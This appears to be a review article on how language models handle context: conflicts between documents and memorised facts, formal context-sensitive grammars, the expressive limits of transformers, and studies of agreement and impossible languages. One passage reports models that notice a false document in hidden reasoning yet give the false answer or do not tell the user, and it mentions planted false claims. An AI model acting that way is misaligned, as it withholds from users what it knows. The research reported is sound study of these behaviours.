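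A coherent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital made all 31 models more likely to give it, which agrees with Xie's conclusion. But in Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question also raised the share of false answers, from 29% to 93%. The same text strongly lowered the share in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. So coherent support seems to make models generally more likely to repeat a false claim, but the increase from a longer passage isn't always due to its argument.

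The three situations are useful for deciding which experiments to compare, but they don't predict the outcome well within each situation, because the model or the phrasing can matter as much as the supposedly dominant factor.

### Changeable facts and unfamiliar names

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports that false contexts in her group's DynamicQA experiments shifted models' answers about permanent facts more than their answers about changing or disputed ones. One might expect the opposite, with a model giving up a changeable fact, such as the name of a prime minister, more readily than a permanent one. A fact's changeability also predicted resistance to the context better and more consistently than the popularity of the topic did.

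This result is inconvenient for retrieval systems, which search for current documents because some facts change. It is also hard to explain by certainty alone, since conflicting training texts should make a model less certain. The result may come partly from the measure used in the experiments, a variant of Du's persuasion score. Suppose a context raises the probability of one answer to 0.9. If the model previously split its probability equally between two answers, the score is 0.53 bits. If it previously gave the other answer 0.9, the score is 2.54 bits. An already divided model can therefore look resistant even when it ends up giving the context's answer.

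Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to each topic's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found no effect. Popularity did predict resistance to contradictory context. This is only weak evidence against the DynamicQA result, because who directed a film rarely changes and the edit counts cover the entire entry rather than the fact in question.

Knowledge from training can also affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't repeat the memorised fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping the relationships between them intact. On reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, the accuracy of all nine models fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real-world fact.

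Accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were invented, and partly recovered when all of them were. A text that mixes real and invented details contradicts more of what the model learned in training than a wholly invented text does, because the model has learned about the real details. Scoring only the memorised answer and the context's answer does not capture this kind of loss of accuracy.

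All of these experiments use artificial conflicts. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents retrieved for real claims, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models resist their context.

### Are there context heads and memory heads?

Several teams have looked for attention heads that settle these conflicts. According to Jeripity Venkata and Fouilhé and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) observed that some heads promote the answer in the context and others promote the memorised one, and Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguished context heads from memory heads. If these roles were fixed, disabling the memory heads should make a model rely more on its context in general.

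In 2025, the team that built ParaConflict, a collection of conflicts that Fouilhé and colleagues also use, found that a head favouring the context can switch to favouring the memorised answer when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The combined effect of changing several heads is also not simply the sum of their individual effects. Changing a single head is therefore an unreliable way to steer a model towards either source.

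The findings may be compatible if a head always performs the same operation but its effect depends on where it attends. Suppose a head copies information from whichever position receives most of its attention. If that position is "London", the head supports the context's answer. If it is "Poland", where earlier layers may have added information about Warsaw, the same head supports the memorised answer. A small change in the prompt could redirect its attention. On this view, "context head" describes what a head does on a particular set of prompts.

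Fouilhé and colleagues also examined where in the network the preference appears. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at each layer, and compared the scores of the two capitals. In every model family, the scores clearly separated only in the second half of the network. The preference becomes readable there, but the components that produce it may be in earlier layers.

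### When the context should win

A model should follow the context when it contains newer information than the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained while Argentina were football world champions, whose answer about the current champions became outdated when Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. A model should also follow the context when the user wants to know what a text says. If it is summarizing a novel in which London is the capital of Poland, it should not correct the novel.

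Following the context is wrong when the user wants the truth and the document is mistaken, or when someone has planted a false claim to mislead the model. If a document says that the capital of Poland is London, the model should answer "London" when asked what the document states and "Warsaw" when asked what the capital is. A model that always follows or always ignores its context will get one of these questions wrong.

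Models can often make this distinction when the instructions are explicit, as the last column of the table shows, though DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were much worse at it. A plausible passage can still interfere. Jeripity Venkata cites a result by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was meant to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

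### Do models tell the user?

Users often attach a document without saying whether the model should follow it or rely on what it learned in training. The model can still be useful if it points out the disagreement. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, using only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They also included two existing sets of conflicts.

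In multiple-choice tests, the models had to briefly justify each answer. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, than in their justifications. Chat services often hide this reasoning, so a user may never learn of a conflict that the model had identified.

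All five models were more likely to keep the correct answer when they mentioned the conflict. This doesn't show that mentioning it helped, because an obvious error is easier both to notice and to reject. Some responses, especially from Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the conflict and still gave the false answer.

Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting a public leaflet or updating personal notes. The models almost always pointed out the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but did so only about 25% of the time when they were most plausible. The models rated plausibility, so a doctor or economist might rate the documents differently. If the ratings are roughly right, users get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to notice.

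Higher stakes made little difference to how often the models pointed out a conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes requests, while GPT-5.4 usually carried them out and corrected the claim. The models also occasionally reported a conflict when the document supported the correct answer, so a warning doesn't prove that the document is wrong.

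## What is a formal context-sensitive rule, and can a transformer compute one?

In the experiments so far, "context" has meant any surrounding text that affects a prediction. The theory of formal grammar uses the word more narrowly. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A context-free rule has the form

$$A\to\gamma$$

and allows the symbol $A$ to become the string $\gamma$ wherever $A$ occurs. A context-sensitive rule has the form

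$$\alpha A\beta\to\alpha\gamma\beta$$

and allows the replacement only where $A$ stands between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which stay as they are. Either of these neighbouring strings may be empty, but $\gamma$ may not, so applying a rule never makes the string shorter.

In the examples below, capital letters are nonterminals, which the grammar still has to replace, and lowercase letters are terminals, which are final. A derivation starts from $S$ and ends when only terminals remain. A grammar's language is the set of all strings it can derive.

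### Deriving aabbcc

A standard example is the language abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. No context-free grammar generates it. The context-free rule $S\to aSb$ can match a's with b's by adding one of each at a time, but there is no similar way to keep three groups equal. A grammar that uses context can do it with these rules:

1. $S\to aSBC$ and $S\to aBC$ each add one a, one $B$ and one $C$.
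2. $CB\to BC$ moves a $B$ to the left past a $C$.
3. $aB\to ab$, $bB\to bb$, $bC\to bc$ and $cC\to cc$ turn capitals into small letters, but only after a suitable left neighbour.

The derivation of aabbcc is

$$S\Rightarrow aSBC\Rightarrow aaBCBC\Rightarrow aaBBCC\Rightarrow aabBCC\Rightarrow aabbCC\Rightarrow aabbcC\Rightarrow aabbcc$$

The contexts in the last four rules enforce the order. Without the swap, $aaBCBC$ could become $aabcBC$, but the derivation would then be stuck because no rule rewrites a $B$ that follows a $c$.

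The swap doesn't fit the strict definition, because $CB\to BC$ changes two symbols at once. Four strict rules with two helper symbols, $W$ and $Z$, have the same effect:

$$CB\to CZ,\qquad CZ\to WZ,\qquad WZ\to WC,\qquad WC\to BC$$

The third step of the derivation then becomes four steps:

$$aaBCBC\Rightarrow aaBCZC\Rightarrow aaBWZC\Rightarrow aaBWCC\Rightarrow aaBBCC$$

The rules $CB\to XB$, $XB\to XC$ and $XC\to BC$ turn $CB$ into $BC$ with a single helper symbol, but they can interfere with one another and turn $CBB$ into $BCC$. The grammar would then also generate aaabbcccc.

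### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky classified grammars by the form of their rules. Each class of languages in this table includes the ones above it:

| Class | Form of rule | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $A\to a$ or $A\to aB$ | Finite automaton | Strings with an even number of a's |
| Context-free | $A\to\gamma$ | Finite automaton with a stack | ab, aabb, aaabbb, … |
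| Context-sensitive | $\alpha A\beta\to\alpha\gamma\beta$ | Linear bounded automaton | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, … |
| Recursively enumerable | Any | Turing machine | Computer programs that eventually stop |

A finite automaton reads a string once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A Turing machine can also write on an unlimited tape. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input. It accepts a string if at least one possible sequence of choices leads to success.

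This machine can check whether a context-sensitive grammar generates a string by applying the rules backwards until it reaches $S$. The rules never shorten a string, so applying them backwards never lengthens it, and the original space is always enough. In 1964, Sige-Yuki Kuroda proved that these grammars and machines define exactly the same languages.

### Sound rules have contexts but need little memory

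Linguists describe many sound changes with rules of the form "A becomes B between C and D". For example, many Americans pronounce the t in "water" as a quick tap of the tongue because it stands between two vowels. A rule of this form, written $CAD\to CBD$, is context-sensitive. But in 1972, C. Douglas Johnson showed that a finite-state machine can apply such rules, as long as they don't rewrite their own output.

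Applying the rule requires a transducer, a finite automaton that writes as it reads. When it reads an A directly after a C, it writes nothing yet. If the next symbol is D, it writes BD. Otherwise, it writes the A unchanged and carries on. However long the word is, it has to remember only whether it has just read C, or C followed by A. Ronald Kaplan and Martin Kay (1994) showed that a sequence of such rules, each applied to the output of the one before, can be combined into a single transducer.

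This changes when a rule can apply repeatedly to the same material. Suppose a rule inserts "ab" between an a and a b. Starting from ab, it produces aabb, then aaabbb, and so on. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to count an unlimited number of a's. The grammar for aabbcc also keeps rewriting its own output, although each of its rules, such as "Z becomes C after W", could be written in the linguists' notation.

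A rule that depends on context therefore doesn't necessarily produce a language that requires a context-sensitive grammar. For example, the English choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next sound, so a finite-state machine can make it. The next section examines this choice in trained models.

### Where human languages lie

Stuart Shieber showed in 1985 that no context-free grammar can fully describe Swiss German sentence structure. *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) summarises his argument. In some subordinate clauses, all the objects come before all the verbs. "That we let the children help Hans paint the house" has the order "we the children Hans the house let help paint". Each verb determines the grammatical case of its object, so "help" requires "Hans" to be in the dative.

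A clause can therefore contain $n$ accusative objects, then $m$ dative objects, then $n$ verbs that take the accusative, then $m$ that take the dative. This pattern is written $a^nb^mc^nd^m$, where $a^n$ means $n$ a's in a row. Shieber used the fact that the strings shared by a context-free language and a regular one always form a context-free language. The strings that Swiss German shares with a suitable regular language are just the clauses with this order. Their pattern isn't context-free, so Swiss German can't be either.

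The argument assumes that such clauses can be of any length. Real speakers soon lose track, and any finite set of sentences is regular, but linguists usually attribute this limit to memory rather than grammar. The full context-sensitive class seems far too large, since it includes many languages unlike any human one and its grammars are hard to parse efficiently. A common hypothesis is that human languages belong to the mildly context-sensitive class, which is just large enough for patterns like the Swiss German one. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld note that some linguists have proposed constructions that need a larger class, but there is no consensus on them.

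### Applying a rule once

A transformer can easily compute a single application of "A becomes B between C and D". One attention head copies the previous token to each position, another copies the next token, and the feedforward network checks whether the three tokens are C, A and D. With left-to-right attention, the position of A can't attend to D because D comes later. The model can still write out the changed string after reading the whole input, because all of it is then left context.

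The heads need position information to find a token's neighbours. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits. Without position information, such a transformer recognises the same languages as a logic whose only operator for referring to other positions is "at some earlier position". *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) lists "contains ab" among the languages that this logic can't define. The logic can express that an a comes somewhere before a b, but not that the two are neighbours.

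An operator for "at the previous position" isn't enough by itself either, because it can check whether a string ends in ab but can't search the whole string. Combining the two operators works, since "contains ab" means that some position has a b with an a just before it.

### Why fixed depth matters

Applying rules repeatedly is harder, because longer strings need longer derivations but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. With the strict grammar above, deriving a string with $n$ of each letter takes $2n^2+n$ steps, which is 10 for aabbcc and 210 when $n$ is 10. Even if separate parts of the string could change at the same time, the first $C$ would still have to pass $n-1$ $B$'s one at a time.

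But a transformer can recognise a string without retracing its derivation. It can check that the letters are in the right order and that

$$\#a=\#b=\#c$$

where $\#a$ is the number of a's. A head can compare two counts by spreading its attention evenly over the text, with a value of 1 at each a, −1 at each b and 0 at each c. The result is $(\#a-\#b)/n$, where $n$ is now the length of the text, so it is 0 exactly when the counts are equal.

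The number of steps in a derivation is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a transformer. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue that Boolean circuits are a better comparison than the Chomsky hierarchy, because a transformer carries out a fixed number of parallel stages. A circuit passes bits through layers of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

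Two classes of circuits matter here. Both have a fixed depth, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits use NOT, AND and OR gates, and AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta list these upper limits for transformers that answer immediately after reading the input:

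| Attention | Numerical precision | Recognises at most |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one top-scoring position | Any rational numbers | $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| Softmax, or equal weight on all top-scoring positions | Fixed number of bits | $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| Softmax, or equal weight on all top-scoring positions | About $\log n$ bits for $n$ tokens | $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |

Precision matters because a head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens gives each one a weight of $1/n$. With a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero once the text is long enough. Logarithmic precision grows slowly with the length of the text, reaching about 20 bits for a million tokens. That is enough to represent counts and positions. Real computers use a fixed number of bits, but theorists often assume logarithmic precision because real texts are also limited in length.

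### The example of parity

The parity language contains every string with an even number of a's. A finite automaton can recognise it with only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", switching between them at each a. But no $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits recognise it, so the transformers in the first two rows of the table don't either.

For softmax attention with higher precision, the answer depends on further assumptions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) sets these out. Hahn showed in 2020 that when a left-to-right softmax transformer predicts strings in the parity language, its error can't shrink to zero as the strings get longer. This is because changing one token out of $n$ affects the output less and less as $n$ grows, but changing a single a to b always switches the right answer.

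In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that recognises parity. For position $i$ in a string of length $n$, its position information includes $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, so if the string contains $k$ a's, the sign of $(-1)^i$ at position $k$ shows whether $k$ is even.

The results are compatible because recognition requires only that the output fall on the right side of a threshold, even by a tiny margin, while Hahn's result rules out predictions that become reliably confident. Strobl and colleagues report that, in practice, transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

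### Which languages are hard for transformers?

The Chomsky hierarchy would rank parity among the easiest languages and aabbcc among the harder ones. For transformers that answer immediately, it is closer to the reverse:

| Language | Chomsky class | Can a transformer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Regular | Only under special assumptions |
| Final order of five shuffled cups | Regular | Probably not |
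| More a's than b's | Context-free | Yes, with enough precision to count |
| abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, … | Context-sensitive | Yes, with enough precision to count |

In the second example, each symbol is an instruction to rearrange five cups, and a string belongs to the language if the cups end up in their original order. There are 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can keep track of the current one. Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class defined by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If so, no $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can do this task. Strobl and colleagues compare it to working out who "the child of the enemy of Ann" is, since each phrase changes which person the expression refers to.

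According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise all regular languages, while fixed-precision transformers can recognise only some of them. But for some families of languages that transformers can recognise, an equivalent recurrent network has to be exponentially larger than the transformer, and an equivalent finite automaton has to be even larger.

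Limiting how deeply phrases can nest also makes grammar easier to process. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a transformer for any context-free grammar of a certain kind whose derivations all have the same fixed depth. The transformer processes the grammar one level at a time, starting from the words, and the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to the depth. The researchers set the attention patterns by hand, so their result shows that suitable networks exist, but not that training would find them.

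### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing intermediate text before it answers, often called a chain of thought. For parity, it could write "odd" or "even" after considering each symbol. For abaa, it would write "odd, odd, even, odd" and reject the string. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next input symbol, so the number of computation steps can grow with the length of the input.

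Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculate how much this adds. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of languages that transformers can recognise by writing $t(n)$ tokens for an input of length $n$, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

The left side is the set of languages that a Turing machine can recognise in time proportional to $t(n)$. The right side is the set that it can recognise using tape proportional to $t(n)+\log n$.

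For the left-hand side, the transformer simulates one step of the machine with each token it writes. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote.

The right-hand side follows from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The machine stores all the written tokens, computes the next one using little extra memory, erases its intermediate work and repeats. If the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to $n$, the machine needs tape proportional to $n$. A linear bounded automaton has that much tape, so the language is at most context-sensitive.

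Together with the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta list, this gives:

| Tokens written before the answer | Languages recognised |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages and some others, but only context-sensitive ones |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly those that a computer can recognise in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | All that a Turing machine can recognise |

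A transformer writing the number of tokens in the second row probably can't recognise every context-sensitive language. Merrill and Sabharwal show that it can't even recognise every context-free language unless there is a way to parse them in roughly $n^2$ steps, which nobody has found. For some context-sensitive languages, even polynomially many tokens are probably not enough.

The upper limits hold for ordinary transformers with logarithmic precision. The constructions showing what transformers can do use a slightly modified design, in which attention divides its weight equally among the top-scoring positions and excludes the current position. They show only that suitable parameters exist, so a model might never learn them, or might write intermediate text that doesn't help.

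### Are transformers context-sensitive language generators?

Rhee (2025), in *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, claims that transformers are "context-sensitive language generators". He describes the prediction of one token by a rule

$$\alpha_tA_t\to\alpha_t\,\tau_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the text so far, $\tau_{t+1}$ is the next token, and the nonterminals $A_t$ and $A_{t+1}$ stand for successive states of the attention mechanism. This has the form of a context-sensitive rule with only a left context. In 1974, Martti Penttonen proved that grammars with only left contexts can generate every context-sensitive language. Rhee concludes that transformers generate context-sensitive languages, in an approximate and probabilistic way.

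The first problem is that a grammar must have a finite number of rules. Each of Rhee's rules contains the entire text so far, which makes the number of rules infinite if texts can grow without limit. An infinite set of such rules could generate any set of strings, including sets that no computer could recognise.

If the model can use only the last $K$ tokens, the number of rules can be finite, but the language is then regular, because a finite automaton could recognize it using one state for every possible sequence of $K$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a $K$ of 1,000, the automaton would need about $10^{4{,}699}$ states, which is finite but far too many to build.

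Penttonen's theorem doesn't imply that every grammar with left contexts is so powerful. The regular rule $A\to aB$, for example, also fits the format, with an empty context. Rhee's rules always keep the only nonterminal at the right-hand end, after finished tokens. A finite grammar has to rewrite nonterminals further back, as the swap rules do, to generate a language of strings such as aabbcc. Rhee remarks that his grammars behave much like regular ones, and he leaves out a formal proof of the step that updates the context.

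The limits on recognition also apply to generation. Because softmax gives every token some probability, a model could in principle produce any string, so researchers often count a string as part of the model's language only if each of its tokens had at least some set probability. Strobl and colleagues report that a transformer that generates a language in this sense can be converted into one that recognises it. A model that writes only the string itself therefore probably can't generate the language of the five cups, even though that language is regular.

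If the model may also write intermediate text, what it can compute depends on the length of that text. It stays within the context-sensitive class if the number of intermediate tokens is proportional to the input length, but can go beyond that class if there is no limit. Rhee's rule reasonably describes how a left-to-right model extends a text, but it doesn't show which languages the model can produce.

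### What trained networks learn

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained small transformers on several patterns found in mildly context-sensitive languages, and compared them with LSTMs. One task was to decide whether a string of a's and b's consisted of the same sequence twice, like "abbabb". They also used mirror images, like "abbbba", which are context-free, and sequences repeated three times. The transformers could attend in both directions. In training, the basic sequence had 1 to 11 letters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

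| Pattern | Network | 1–11 letters | 12 letters | 13 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | Transformer | 99.5 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | LSTM | 97.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Repeated twice | Transformer | 99.5 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| | LSTM | 97.2 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Repeated three times | Transformer | 99.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| | LSTM | 99.4 | 98.6 | 87.5 |

The transformers did slightly better than the LSTMs on new strings of lengths seen in training, but no better than guessing when the basic sequence was one letter longer. Some attention heads matched each letter with its counterpart in the other copy, so the transformers had learned something relevant to the task. Other models appeared to count symbols.

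High accuracy on familiar lengths doesn't require checking every pair of letters. The wrong strings were random, and five pairs in a random string all match only once in 32 cases, so comparing a few pairs would reject most of the longer ones. But an incomplete check would probably still work for 12 letters, so incomplete checking can't explain the collapse.

Position information is a more likely cause. When a string contains only two different letters, a head can't find a letter's counterpart by matching identical letters, so it has to use positions, and longer strings have positions that never occurred in training. Veitsman's fine-tuned GPT-2, by contrast, handled longer strings when it could search for a character that occurred only once.

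### Predicting which tasks carry over to longer strings

Veitsman and colleagues based their predictions on C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition and compare the counts. For aabbcc, a program can check that a, b and c occur equally often and in that order. No C-RASP program recognises parity for strings of every length.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, examine the hypothesis that a transformer can carry a task over to longer strings if and only if a C-RASP program can solve it. It has predicted many experimental results well, but there is an apparent counterexample. If parity strings can contain no more than $k$ a's, a program can simply list the permitted numbers. When $k$ is 4, the condition is

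$$\#a=0\ \text{ or }\ \#a=2\ \text{ or }\ \#a=4$$

According to the hypothesis, transformers should therefore learn this limited version for any $k$. But in experiments, they failed to generalize it to longer strings when $k$ was only 50.

Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the models would need far more training examples. They prove that the number of examples sufficient for learning grows at most exponentially with the size of the shortest program. The list for limited parity grows in proportion to $k$, so the number of examples may grow exponentially with $k$. To check whether a string has more than $k$ a's, a program needs only the number $k$, which takes about 20 binary digits if $k$ is a million. In the researchers' experiments, transformers generalized to longer strings much better on such counting tasks than on limited parity.

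The explanation is plausible, but the proof shows only that exponentially many examples are enough for limited parity. It doesn't show that a transformer needs that many, and the failures might have another cause, such as the training method.

### How long must the training strings be?

Yang and colleagues ask how long training strings must be for a learner to be sure of the right program, if it knows the program's maximum size. Two different programs within that limit may give the same answers on all short strings, so the training strings must be long enough to tell any two apart. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even if conditions are nested only two levels deep. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers.

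The proof uses equations such as $x\cdot y=z$, in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Any system of such equations can be turned into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equations. If someone could calculate how long the training strings must be, they could find out whether the equations have a solution by trying every string up to that length. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all such systems.

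Transformers with fixed precision are more predictable. Yang and colleagues show that training strings need to be at most exponentially long in the size of the program, and that some programs require strings that long. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so this result suggested that the learner might need a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced that number to a single exponential by showing that the learner needs only strings with a short description, such as "a million a's, then b". Ignoring constants, a program of size 10 would need about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, examples instead of $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits.

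These results describe an ideal learner that considers every possible program and chooses one that fits all the examples. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also notes that the guarantees based on C-RASP assume an idealised form of learning. Real training adjusts a network's parameters gradually and may fail even if the examples are sufficient. But the impossibility result is about all programs together, and individual tasks can be much easier. For example, Yang and colleagues cite a proof that one-level programs, such as one that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, need only fairly short training strings.

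In a 2021 experiment, the length of the training examples mattered more than the size of the model. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit addition, but models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain point, more training examples made little difference.

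## Do trained models follow grammatical rules of context?

A transformer may be able to compute a rule and still not learn it from text. Training might instead produce a shortcut that usually gives the same answer, or a mixture of rule and shortcut. Researchers have most often used subject–verb agreement to tell these apart.

### Subject–verb agreement

A verb agrees with its subject, which may be the first noun in the sentence, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", or the noun nearest the verb, as in "The cabinet's keys are". To get both right, a model has to find the subject, and no rule that counts words or nouns does this consistently.

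In an influential early test, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) examined whether LSTMs could match a verb's number to its subject's. A network trained specifically to choose the verb's number made errors in fewer than 1% of sentences, but its error rate rose when nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. A network trained only to predict the next word made such errors much more often.

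A model can also answer correctly by relying on word associations, since "dogs" and "bark" often occur together. In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, producing nonsense like "The ideas near the chair sleep". LSTMs trained on next-word prediction still mostly chose correctly in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian.

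Later tests used large collections of minimal pairs. The best known, BLiMP (2020), has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Current models generally do well on the agreement pairs.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested a harder kind of agreement, in which the verb comes before its noun. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because the next word is "1". They gave 360 such prompts to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All the models predicted "are" when the answer was plural. When it was singular, the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and those with 8 billion or more were always right.

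The small models could do the subtraction, and they still gave the right number after the verb "are", even when this produced "there are 1 dog". When the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were given the wrong verb, they often changed the number to agree with it, so after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

### How earlier sentences change the judgment

Agreement depends only on the sentence that contains the verb. If a model's probabilities reflected grammar alone, then for a grammatical sentence $s$ and its ungrammatical partner $s'$, the difference

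$$D(c)=\log P(s\mid c)-\log P(s'\mid c)$$

would stay positive whatever text $c$ came before.

Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-2 and five OPT models on minimal pairs preceded by other sentences in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2023). Randomly chosen, unrelated text had little effect on the models' choices, but sentences with the same grammatical structure as the test pair had a large effect. The models chose the grammatical sentence more often when these preceding sentences were grammatical and less often when they contained errors. Longer contexts strengthened both effects.

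It is reasonable for a model trained to predict text to expect more agreement errors after seeing several, since someone who has just written ten sentences with such errors will probably write another. A minimal pair therefore measures what the model expects in a particular text, and only indirectly its judgment of grammar. A score from isolated sentences may not hold in the middle of a badly written document.

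### Languages that people supposedly could not learn

Researchers also change the grammar of the training text to see which patterns a model has trouble learning. Linguists call a language impossible if no child could learn it in the normal way. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn such languages just as easily as real ones, and that studying the models therefore teaches us nothing about human language.

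Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering a collection of English text in various ways and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, with five runs per version. They compared each model's perplexity on its own language with that of a control model trained on English or something very close to it:

| Change to each English sentence | Perplexity |
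|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens at random | Highest |
| Shuffle by a fixed pattern for each sentence length | Second highest |
| Shuffle by a fixed pattern within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Lower, especially for small windows |
| Put every second token first, then the rest | Close to English |
| Reverse all or part of the sentence | Slightly above the control |
| Move the verb's number marker four places to the right | Barely above the control |

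The random shuffle in the first row destroys information about word order, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on it. A sentence of ten different tokens has $10!$ possible orders, so shuffling it can add at most $\log_2 10!\approx 21.8$ bits of uncertainty. The other changes are reversible, so they leave the total uncertainty of a sentence unchanged. A perfect predictor would therefore reach the same average log loss per token on these versions as on the corresponding control, and any difference in GPT-2's loss reflects how hard they were for it to learn.

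In the last row, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb. In the control language, S comes directly after "clean". Since perplexity hardly differed, Kallini and colleagues looked at the log loss on the marker, which was lowest in the control language throughout training. A rule based on counting tokens was also easier for the models than one based on counting words.

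Activation patching showed that the models trained on counting rules solved the problem in much the same way as the control model. Information about the subject's number stayed at the subject until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker. The control model learned this earlier and had nearly perfect results after about 1,500 training steps.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours real languages because words that help predict one another tend to be close together. The results for shuffling within windows fit this explanation because larger windows move related words further apart.

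### Is counting harder than grammar?

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) describes a flaw in the comparison between the two marker positions. The control marker is next to its verb, while the other is four places away, so the test can't separate the effect of counting from that of distance. Linguists' actual claim is about long-distance rules, which in human languages often depend on phrases but, as far as anyone knows, never on counting.

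English questions illustrate the difference. To turn a statement with "will" into a question, speakers move the main clause's "will" to the front, wherever it is in the sentence. In "The dog will bark", it is the third word, and the question is "Will the dog bark?" In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", it is the eighth word, and the earlier "will" stays in place. In "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark", the first "will" moves and the last one stays.

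Hunter proposes comparing two languages that both separate the marker from its verb. One would place the marker four words after the verb, as in "He clean it with a big S red broom". The other would place it after the verb's object, as in "He clean it S with a big red broom". If GPT-2 learned the second language more easily, that would be evidence that it is biased toward rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words. Building the second language requires a grammatical analysis of every sentence, and linguists disagree about some of these analyses.

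In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) question the result more directly. They repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, using Wikipedia text and the same small GPT-2 design. In most cases, the model learned the altered language as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily, including in one of the comparisons for English. Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions, so it did not separate the real languages from the impossible ones.

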